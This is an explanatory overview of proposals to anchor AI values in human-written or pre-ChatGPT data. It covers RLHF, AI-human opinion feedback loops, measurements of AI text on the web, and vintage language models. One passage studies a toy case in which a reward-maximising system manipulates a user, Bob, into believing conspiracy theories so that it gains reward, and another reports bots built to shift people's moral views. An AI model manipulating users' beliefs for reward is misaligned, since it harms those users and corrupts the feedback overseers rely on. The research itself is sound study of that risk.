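# Anchoring AI values in human-written and pre-AI data

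## What does it mean to anchor an AI's values in human data, and why would anyone do it?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets its values from data. Some of that data is ordinary writing, which the model learns to imitate, and some is judgments about which answers are good. People produced almost all of this data until a few years ago. Now AI systems write some of what people read and much of what developers train models on, and using these systems every day may change people's views.

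Anchoring is a proposal to keep a body of human writing or human judgments apart from AI influence (the effect of AI systems on what people think and write) and use it to set or check a model's values. Such a body of data is called an anchor. One example is a frozen corpus, a collection of text that excludes anything written after a chosen date, such as ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Old opinion surveys could also serve as anchors, as could panels of people who judge model answers without AI help.

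An anchor supplies or checks an alignment target, meaning the values, preferences or rules that developers train a system to follow. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines an alignment target more bluntly, as a data structure used to steer model behaviour. This definition is helpful here because values reach a model as files of text, ratings or written principles, and somebody had to collect each file from particular sources at a particular time.

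### How a model acquires values

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of web text. That text is full of values, so nobody needs to pick them out at this stage. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the public documentation of six model families and describes a fairly standard sequence. Developers first fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good answers. They then collect preference data by showing raters two or more answers to the same prompt and asking them to pick the best one.

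Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The usual formula sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. The developers then train the assistant to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A newer method trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

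In early projects, a small number of people made the choices. Where projects gave details, Chalkidis found rater pools of 30 to 40 people, most of them under 35 and highly educated, and datasets of roughly 50,000 to 200,000 comparisons. With AI feedback, a model chooses instead of a human rater. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats the human judge and the machine judge as two separate probability functions, because the second may not match the first. According to Chalkidis, Meta and Alibaba acknowledge in their documents for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 that most of the training data is now model-generated. Chalkidis also finds it unclear from OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 documents whether they used any human preference data.

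Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied which stage of post-training most shapes a model's values. They asked small open models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at intervals during training. Fine-tuning on example answers changed the models' values substantially and early. Fine-tuning one Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real users' conversations with ChatGPT models, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca instead, a machine-generated set of instructions and answers, made it more likely to support immigration but hardly more neutral. Preference training afterwards changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express nearly the same values. It did change the models' values when the researchers built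 pairs of answers that differed in values. AI systems had written the answers in both fine-tuning datasets, so fine-tuning, the stage that mattered most in this experiment, passed on the values of earlier models.

Finally, somebody has to check the result, and a common method is to ask the model opinion-poll questions and compare its answers with the public's, which provide a standard from outside the AI system. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) did this for the United States and found that, on most topics, the models of the time differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback seemed to widen the gap.

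### The feedback loop

Human data may not stay independent of AI. Suppose a widely used model leans towards one side of a disputed question, and some of its users come to lean the same way. They write posts and answer polls, and a few of them rate model answers for a living. The developer of the next model collects these posts and ratings as evidence of what people value, and trains towards them. An evaluator then compares the new model with a fresh poll and reports a good match. Part of that match results from the previous model's influence on its users, even though nobody has lied or miscalculated.

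*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. In the model, a group of people and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes private measurements, reports a current estimate to the adviser, and receives the adviser's summary of everyone's estimates. People treat the summary as independent evidence, though it already includes their own earlier estimates. They therefore count those estimates twice and become overconfident, and the adviser then learns from their overconfident estimates.

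Let N be the number of participants including the adviser, λ₁ the weight the adviser gives each person, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the adviser. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, the group finds the true number. If it is above 1, the group settles with growing confidence on a false one. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are just over 0.1, although people may well give less weight to an adviser who speaks for a very large crowd. The theorem is about facts, and many questions of value may have no true answer, but a group can still grow surer of a value because it hears its own opinion repeated.

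Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use by measuring how varied the moral, political and religious concepts were in users' messages across about 838,000 WildChat conversations. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer GPT version. The other evidence is weaker. Among the heaviest users, the estimated effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two, and with GPT-3.5 the variety of value-laden concepts rose over the year. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and something other than the GPT version could have changed on the switch dates.

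Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that much alignment research treats preferences as stable and external to the system, even though the system helps form them.

### A worked example

Suppose 60% of a population hold some view and the model they use favours it. In each round, the model persuades a tenth of the people who do not yet hold the view, so after t rounds the share who hold it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9ᵗ. One developer measures opinion again after every round and uses the new figure as the target. Another keeps the first measurement as the target throughout.

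| Round | People who hold the view | Re-measured target | Fixed target | Gap between people and fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60% | 0 points |
| 1 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 60% | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 67.6% | 67.6% | 60% | 7.6 points |
| 5 | 76.4% | 76.4% | 60% | 16.4 points |
| 10 | 86.1% | 86.1% | 60% | 26.1 points |

A model that matches the re-measured target scores as perfectly aligned in every round, even as the minority shrinks from 40% to 14%. The fixed target shows the change but not its cause. The table would be the same if a tenth of the remaining minority had changed their minds each round because of new evidence or conversations with their neighbours. In that case, a developer who held the model to the original 60% would be holding it to an opinion that people had good reason to abandon.

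*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works through a similar choice for systems that learn by maximising a reward. In its toy case, a system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first (a reward of −100), but once he believes the theories he approves (+100 each time). If the reward follows Bob's opinion at each moment, the best policy over any run longer than two steps is to convert him. If it follows his initial opinion, the system leaves him alone. But if Bob already believed the theories at the start, rewarding the system by his initial opinion makes it feed him conspiracy theories indefinitely. This matters for pre-AI anchors because a dataset from 2021 records people whom social media and everything else had already shaped.

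AI influence can also keep people's values from changing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, imagine that everyone has a personal assistant with a running estimate M of its user's values V. At each step, the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, and the assistant pulls the user towards the estimate by α(M − V). Since M is an average over the user's past, the assistant pulls the user towards values they used to hold. People in this model use the assistant more the closer M is to V, regardless of their circumstances, so they can keep trusting it even when their values and its estimate no longer suit those circumstances. A target fixed at the first measurement corresponds to λ = 0. Tomašev and colleagues warn that targets that do not adapt risk value lock-in, the entrenchment of present values, and any case for privileging the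 past has to address that risk.

### The steel analogy

People who want to preserve pre-AI text often compare it to low-background steel. Steelmaking draws in air, which has carried traces of radioactive fallout since the first nuclear tests in 1945, so steel made since then is slightly radioactive. Chemistry World's *Low-background steel* explains that some specialist jobs need steel made before the tests. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (Pant, 2025) gives the example of the battleship USS Indiana, whose hull was used in a shielded room for measuring radioactivity in the human body. In this analogy, ChatGPT's release corresponds to the first nuclear test, and text written before it corresponds to the uncontaminated steel.

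Pant, a former technology chief at The New York Times, also points out where the comparison with low-background steel fails. People still write without AI, so the supply of human text is not limited to what already exists, though manufacturers can also make new low-background steel. Instruments can measure radioactivity in metal, but calling prose "contaminated" is a judgment. An early date also doesn't prove that a person wrote a text, since the Associated Press was already publishing automated reports on company earnings in 2015.

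Most efforts to secure pre-AI text have aims other than anchoring AI values. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues argue for wider access to data from before 2022 on grounds of quality and competition. They worry about model collapse, in which models get worse as developers repeatedly train them on model output. If 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue ones, a sample of 20 people will probably contain no red hats. A model trained on that sample will write only about blue hats, so the next sample of the web will contain even fewer red ones. They also worry that firms that already own old data can shut out newcomers. Pant wants to secure pre-AI text for historians, linguists and reference services as well as AI developers.

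Using such text to decide what a model should value is a further proposal that needs its own argument, since a text can be excellent training material but a poor moral guide. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues look to the past because they are concerned about lock-in, but they want models to learn how moral views change, which is close to the opposite of fixing those views as they stood on a particular date.

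### Provenance and AI influence

Provenance is the record of who or what produced a text or judgment, when and how. It is most of what matters for avoiding model collapse, but it is not enough for anchoring values, because a text can carry AI influence even when its provenance shows that a person wrote it. Suppose a woman discusses immigration with a chatbot for months and then writes an essay on the subject by hand, without any device. A provenance check would correctly find that she wrote it, and the essay is as good as any other fresh human prose. But it is much weaker evidence of what people think when AI has not influenced them. Such influence is plausible, since *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports that people who wrote with the help of a model that favoured one side of a question shifted their own opinions.

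Text can also fail a test of human authorship when the opinion in it is entirely a person's own, as when a man asks a model to translate views he settled on decades ago. Mixed cases are harder to judge. In the experiments reported in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants had to edit an AI-written paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, and their edits were much rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected. The paragraph may have matched their opinions well, or they may have settled for it, and their signature under it would look the same either way.

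The main kinds of anchor differ in which part of provenance they can establish.

| Anchor | What it can certify | What it cannot certify |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen corpus, old survey or old moral dataset | Date: the material existed by a given day | That a person wrote every text in it, or that people still hold the values in it |
| Text with a signed declaration of human authorship | Author: a named person vouches for the text | That the declaration is true, or what shaped the author's views |
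| Text selected by content credentials (signed data about a file's origin and editing), watermark or legal label | Process: which tools made or changed the file, where a record survives | Anything about files without a record, or what the writer had read beforehand |
| Judgments from a verified rater pool | Rater: a real and distinct person gave the judgment | That the judgment is stable, considered or free of AI influence |

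Detectors, which estimate from the wording alone whether AI wrote a text, can help to filter a collection but certify nothing.

Even the date of a text depends on trusting whoever recorded it. One record in *dendro lowbackground*, a public dataset of dated texts, gives 6 June 2017 as the date by which a physics paper existed. The evidence comes from a single archive, and the record includes a warning that anyone who compromised the archive could change the date. Certificates of human authorship can allow AI influence by design. The Authors Guild's Human Authored programme, as Pant describes it, let writers use AI for research and brainstorming as long as they wrote the text themselves.

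Verifying the rater leaves the most questions open. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly reversed the preferences people had just stated between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Someone who doesn't notice a reversed answer may not be able to say where the original came from. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility, so far untested, that working conditions also affect the labels paid raters give. All of these problems could occur in a panel of people who had never used a chatbot.

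## How far has AI already reached into human writing and opinion?

Anyone anchoring AI values in human writing needs to know how much of the available writing came from AI and how far AI has changed what people write and think themselves. Estimates of the amount of AI text on the web differ widely. There is less evidence of AI's influence on people, but that influence matters more for choosing the cutoff date of a frozen corpus.

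### AI text on the web

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of the English-language web pages it sampled from July 2026. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of the web about once a month and supplies much of the text used in pretraining. The researchers drew 10,000 random pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the pages through Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted a page as showing significant signs of AI if it scored 0.2 or more.

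That figure is fairly low because a snapshot mixes new pages with old ones. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the share was 35%. The two figures are consistent if about a quarter of the snapshot dates from after the release and the share among older pages is about 1%, since 0.26 × 35% + 0.74 × 1% is roughly 10%. But according to the Pew Research Center, only 10–15% of pages state a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset.

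The 1% in this calculation is the share of pages from before ChatGPT that the detector flagged as AI-written. Pew attributes most of it to error, because Pangram's commercial detector flagged very few of the same pages. If the error rate has stayed the same, humans wrote nearly a tenth of the pages flagged in July 2026. The detector also misses some AI pages, which lowers the estimate of AI's share.

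Commercial sites contain far more AI text than the sites of universities and government bodies. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a second and much larger study, found nearly the same ranking but higher levels of AI text.

| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, early 2021 | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
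| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Pew's 2026 figure for .gov comes from about five flagged pages out of 669, so the small differences at the bottom of the table mean little. Academics may also be writing with AI despite the low share on .edu sites. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of vocabulary in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, which implies that language models processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

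### Why the estimates differ

Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and estimated that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. For English pages alone, the figure was 32.8%. That is more than three times Pew's estimate, although both teams relied mainly on the same detector.

One difference is that Visokay and colleagues correct for the detector's errors. In its simplest form, the correction estimates the true share of AI pages as (q − f)/(s − f), where q is the share of pages that the detector flags, f is its false positive rate and s is the share of AI pages that it catches. Visokay and colleagues found that the detector caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text in benchmark tests. With that figure, Pew's 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives 12.6%, so this correction explains only a small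 part of the gap.

The two teams also set the detector differently. In the larger study, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with Pew's 1%. This suggests a looser setting, which would also catch more real AI text. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other boilerplate and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Pew scored the whole body text, so leftover menus may have diluted the signs of AI.

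The larger study also has weaknesses. Its detector flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language, so a modest change in its error rate since then would shift the estimate considerably. A second detector, meant as an independent check on English pages, did little better than chance on ordinary web text. The true share for English pages in mid-2026 could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

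Studies of new material give higher figures because they leave out old pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) took the earliest archived copy of each page in their sample and tested its longest paragraph. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published English websites were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles and listicles, which firms publish in bulk to attract search traffic. It counts an article as AI-written only if most of the text appears to be AI-generated, yet its figure for the first quarter of 2026 is 49.9%.

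Graphite's estimate of AI's share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that growth in AI's share of the whole web has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year to 8.1. Both could be right, because if half of new articles come from AI and most old pages do not, AI's share of the whole web will keep rising even when its share of new articles stays flat.

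Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than human pages were, on their measure, and had about twice the average score for positive sentiment. Some of this may come from the kind of site that uses AI, since marketing copy was already cheerful and repetitive before chatbots. Still, a developer who treated the recent web as a record of what people think would collect more uniform and more positive views than the ones people wrote themselves.

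### Changes in how people speak

It is hard to tell from written text whether AI has changed people's own word choices, because a chatbot may have written the text. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, therefore studied unscripted speech from 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They compared about 11 million words from before 2022 with about 11 million from 2023 to 2025, leaving out 2022 as a transition year. They looked for 34 words that earlier research had found chatbots overuse, 20 of which occurred in the podcasts, and tracked synonyms for comparison.

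The AI-associated words became more common, while their synonyms barely changed. The weighted average log ratio of later to earlier frequency was 0.210 for the AI-associated words and 0.033 for the synonyms, and the synonyms' figure was not significantly different from zero. If these are natural logarithms, the rises are about 23% and 3%. "Surpass" went from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words, but "realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer, and the rise in "delve", the best-known chatbot word, was not statistically significant. "Align" also rose, perhaps because podcasters now talk more about aligning AI.

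Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open. Many of these words were already becoming more common in writing before ChatGPT, and the researchers had no record of which speakers used chatbots or read their output. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a larger study that attributes a rise in such words to ChatGPT. That study covered about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, and used a synthetic control, which combines comparable series to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. Speakers often read academic talks from a script that a chatbot may have helped to write, so the podcasts are better evidence of a change in people's own speech.

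It is unclear how long these habits last. In biomedical abstracts, "delve" fell from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that writers may have begun to avoid it because it is seen as a sign of AI. People can evidently drop a word once they notice it, but they may find it harder to notice a change in what they consider important.

### Changes in what people value

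Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested for such a change in a preregistered experiment with 200 US adults. Each participant considered three real dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to others, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner is happy in the current one. For each, they wrote advice to the person facing it and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

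Only the second dilemma involved AI. Three groups of 50 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, generally for up to ten minutes. The models were told to help participants think without recommending a decision or arguing for any value. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations and could not reply.

The questionnaire measured four broad groups of values: openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE), which covers achievement and power, conservation (CO), which covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence (ST), or concern for others. The researchers first subtracted each person's average rating, so that the scores showed priorities and not a general habit of giving high marks. They then calculated

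personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE)/7 − (5·CO + 5·ST)/10,

where the weights are the numbers of questions in each group. A positive score means that a person gives more weight to personal than to social values.

Personal focus rose more after the conversation than in the reading group, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, with each answer given on a scale from 1 to 6. Psychologists would call these differences, of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, small to medium. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, meaning that participants gave more weight to success and status. Their reported concern for others did not fall by a comparable amount.

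The shift was brief: after the third dilemma, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. The reading group had also read AI text, so the experiment measures what conversation adds to reading. The effect of AI compared with no AI could be larger or smaller. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to reflect may explain part of the result.

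The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot prompted to change people's moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had none. Neither experiment had people use a chatbot daily, as 24% of US adults told Pew they do. A single shift that fades in minutes would matter little to a record of settled values, but such shifts would matter more if they built up with repeated use, or if people often wrote posts or answered surveys just after a chat.

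The advice that participants wrote also reused words from their chats. They typed it themselves in an editor that blocked pasting, yet it shared more words with their own chatbot's messages than with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The overlap was 5 to 7 percentage points higher, measured as a share of the distinct content words in the advice.

### Where to set the cutoff date

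ChatGPT's release is the usual cutoff for pre-AI data because AI text was rare on the web before it and spread quickly afterwards. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with AI text grew by only 0.2 percentage points a year between January 2019 and February 2023. They also ran a newer commercial detector on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. The release is also a practical cutoff because it was a public event with an exact date.

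This evidence is partly circular. Graphite assumes that people wrote the articles published before ChatGPT, and uses those articles to measure the detectors' false positive rates. Visokay and colleagues make nearly the same assumption about pages from before 2022. Their check with the commercial detector makes the assumption more credible, but the same company built both detectors. A tool that detects text from recent chatbots may also miss older kinds of machine text.

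Websites published machine-generated text for years before 2022, including machine translations and template-written news such as the Associated Press's earnings reports. Marketing firms used GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to developers in 2020, to write copy. Visokay and colleagues accept that GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced some web text but consider the amount negligible, and none of these web studies measures it separately. For an anchor, the kind of text matters as well as the amount. A machine translation mostly preserves the original writer's views, though it can distort them, and an earnings report contains few views. GPT-3 copy is more of a problem because the model determined the content.

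A cautious developer could therefore stop at the end of 2021. This loses only eleven months of material compared with the usual date, and excludes whatever the first GPT-3.5 models wrote for developers during 2022. Going back to early 2020 would also exclude GPT-3's output, but would lose most of what people wrote about the pandemic. Either cutoff should be applied to the date of the archive snapshot, since most pages show no publication date and a site's owner can change one that is shown. If the archive is sound, a page in a December 2021 snapshot must have existed by then.

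If the only concern were AI-written text, a 2023 cutoff would be nearly as good as one before ChatGPT. In the second half of that year, Pew's detector flagged 2.8% of .com pages as AI-written, against about 1% before ChatGPT, and a developer could filter out many of the extra pages. But millions of people were using chatbots by then, and some of them wrote pages that would pass the filter. A few months of use may have changed their views very little, though nobody can now check, because they wrote the pages themselves and there is no record of what they would have written without chatbots.

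## What does it take to train a model only on text from before AI?

After choosing a cutoff date, a developer has to find enough text from before it and keep newer text out. The researchers with the most practice at this build vintage models, which are language models trained only on text from before a historical date. Their cutoff dates are about a century ago, so some of their difficulties would not arise with a cutoff of 2021 or 2022.

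### How much text there is

Developers measure text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) report that recent publicly documented models, such as DeepSeek v3 and Qwen 3, trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. GPT-3, from 2020, used 300 billion.

The best-known list of pre-AI sources is a website that the programmer John Graham-Cumming started in 2023 and named after low-background steel. It links to a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books and a 2020 archive of public code. These sources are useful but small. English Wikipedia, for example, has only a few billion words. Its editors also try to keep their own opinions out of it.

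The list also includes wordfreq, a table of how often people use each word in more than 40 languages. Its creator, Robyn Speer, froze it with data up to 2021 and explains in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* that AI text has made newer word counts unreliable. Researchers can't train a language model on a table of counts, but they can use it as a baseline to check whether a word such as "delve" has become more common.

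Libraries hold much more. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library with 242 billion tokens of text, about 44% of it in English. About 60% of the slightly larger full scanned collection is dated between 1820 and 1920. Another 32% has no usable date, so a developer with a strict cutoff must date those volumes another way or leave them out. A companion project, *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026), adds 16.3 billion tokens from about 1.5 million newspaper scans. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931.

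Common Corpus is larger still, with about two trillion tokens of out-of-copyright or openly licensed material, including a lot of computer code. Some of its financial documents date from 2024, so it is not a pre-AI collection. But its books and periodicals are labeled with a year of creation, which lets a developer apply a cutoff date to them.

| Collection | Tokens | Period | Share of 36 trillion |
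|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional Newspapers | 16.3 billion | 1795–1930 | 0.05% |
| Institutional Books 1.0 | 242 billion | Mostly 1820–1920 | 0.7% |
| Estimate by Levine and colleagues | Over 1 trillion | Before 1931 | About 3% |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion | Up to 2024 | 5.6% |

The shares are rough because the projects split text into tokens differently, and the collections overlap, so the rows cannot be added up.

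For a 2022 cutoff, most of the text would come from archived web pages. GPT-3's developers started from 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl pages in 2020, so finding enough text is unlikely to be the obstacle, but getting permission to use it might be. Langlais and colleagues cite a finding that, by 2024, websites' terms of service restricted the crawling of 45% of C4, a standard web dataset whose pages date from 2019. Most old books don't have this problem because their copyright has expired.

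### Printed books from before 2022

One advantage of printed books is that nobody can edit a copy after it leaves the press. In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, which runs a large database of book records, was offering to source printed books for AI developers. Part of the books' appeal was that they contained no AI-generated text. Nine days later, according to a 404 Media follow-up, ISBNdb said that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and that its web page had been "a test of market interest". ISBNdb thought there might be demand for such books, but the service never existed.

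Court records that drew attention in 2025 show that Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the originals away. A federal judge ruled that training on legally purchased books was fair use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company buys books through regular commercial markets and that none of its programmes acquires or destroys rare or antiquarian books, as Sataua (2026) reports in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam'*. That account doesn't suggest that Anthropic bought the books to avoid AI text, and well-edited books would be good training data anyway.

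Sataua also describes a request from a company called 2077AI to several Dutch antiquarian booksellers. It listed 3,001 titles for shipment to China, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021. Those dates would suit a buyer who wanted the newest books from before ChatGPT, but 2077AI did not answer Fortune's questions and the purpose of the request is unknown.

### A model from 1930

talkie, which Levine and colleagues released in April 2026, was the largest vintage model they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and it read 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because US copyright on works up to that date has expired. They kept mainly to English because checking the data requires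 close familiarity with the documents, and they are native English speakers.

To measure how much the old text hurt performance, they trained a second model with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a modern web dataset. This model was also trained on 260 billion tokens, according to *talkie web 13b base tf*, the documentation of a converted copy. A difference in scores must therefore come from the kind of text, not its quantity.

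talkie did worse than its twin on average in standard tests. Some of the questions needed knowledge that nobody had in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. On basic language understanding and numeracy, the two models performed similarly. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and differences in subject matter explain the remaining gap, but they have not worked out how much each contributes.

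The style of modern tests can also put a vintage model at a disadvantage. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They tested it on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They first removed scenes that depended on modern knowledge, then had a Claude model rewrite some of the rest in nineteenth-century prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

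| Model | Timeless scenes, modern prose | Same kind of scenes, old prose |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Removing the modern topics made little difference, but changing the style nearly closed the gap between talkie and Qwen3-4B. However, Qwen3-4B is much smaller than talkie and was trained on far more text, so this does not show that old text is as good as modern text for training.

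A vintage model doesn't necessarily know its own period best. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, scored models in two ways. When it compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers, the talkie model led in every category before it was trained for conversation. On the other scoring, the conversational version got 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A modern model has probably been trained on much of the old material too, along with a century of historians' writing about it.

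Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in summer 2026. *Chronologic*, which appeared in September, still used the 13-billion-parameter version, and no successor seems to have come out by early December.

### How later facts get in

Temporal leakage is material from after the cutoff date that gets into a frozen corpus or a model trained on it. Levine and colleagues name two main sources, which are modern documents with wrong dates and old documents with later introductions or footnotes. To catch these, they built a classifier based on n-grams (short runs of consecutive words) and used it to remove documents that looked too modern.

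This can work on obvious cases, since a text that mentions a "personal computer" can't be from 1930. But the classifier judged whole documents, and a Victorian novel with a two-page introduction from 1975 consists almost entirely of Victorian phrases. An article on banking law from 1936 may also be hard to date, because it may use nearly the same phrases as one from 1930.

Some later material still got through. When asked who was US president in 1936, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws, with some mistakes in the dates. The released model can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

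Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to probable sources. The model could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, five years after its cutoff date. The likely source was a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The library record for a series may give the year of the first volume, so the date filter let much later volumes through.

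This problem was visible in the source data. Cargnelutti and colleagues had left periodicals out of their own analysis of dates because the date fields tended to give the publication's lifespan rather than the volume's year. Checking for expired copyright would not have helped with the House journal, because US federal publications are in the public domain even when they are new.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives an idea of how much later text can remain after careful work. Its corpus contains 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and an audit found that between 0.04% and 0.38% of its bytes came from after the cutoff. That is very roughly 1 to 12 million words, and the audit may have missed more.

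Outsiders can check a corpus for leaks only if they have the text. Luo and colleagues released their corpus, but talkie's was not public when the model came out, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted in a post also called *Introducing talkie*.

### Scanning errors

All of talkie's text first appeared on paper, so software had to convert page images into text, a process called optical character recognition (OCR). Conventional OCR programs struggle with old print and complicated layouts. In one machine transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Emerald City" became "Emerald Cit4", and much of the surrounding passage is even harder to read.

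Levine and colleagues measured the effect of OCR errors by training models on two versions of the same pre-1931 texts, one produced by conventional OCR and one typed out by people. With the same amount of computation, the OCR version gave only 30% of the performance of the human version, averaged over 63 tests. Using simple rules to remove typical errors raised this to about 70%, so cleaning is well worth doing but does not fully replace human transcription.

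Newer systems use vision-language models, which generate the text from an image much as a chatbot generates a reply. They are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts. A text written a century before AI existed can therefore contain a model's words, and checking its publication date won't reveal them.

In a damaged advertisement from Boston Public Library's newspapers, Tesseract, a conventional text-recognition program, read "Storage-Rooms may be found" as "Ste age Revs s may he found". A vision-language model got the words right by filling in the missing letters. That guess was harmless, but in a damaged editorial the same kind of guess could change the writer's opinion. Readers can see that Tesseract's garbled text is wrong, but they would have little reason to check an error that reads smoothly.

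Cargnelutti and colleagues ran both kinds of OCR on the whole newspaper collection and published both transcriptions, so users can compare them. The vision-language model produced 16.3 billion tokens and Tesseract 14.7 billion. The difference probably includes real text that Tesseract could not read. But vision-language models also invent words and sometimes repeat a token endlessly, so a higher count does not prove a better transcription.

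The newspaper team estimates that using frontier models for the job would have cost $250,000 to $800,000, at $15 to $50 per million tokens. The team avoided most of this expense by cutting each page into small pieces and running a 3-billion-parameter model on eight graphics processors. At frontier-model prices, transcribing talkie's 260 billion tokens would cost about $4 million to $13 million. Levine and colleagues are developing their own OCR system for historical text and plan to transcribe talkie's corpus again.

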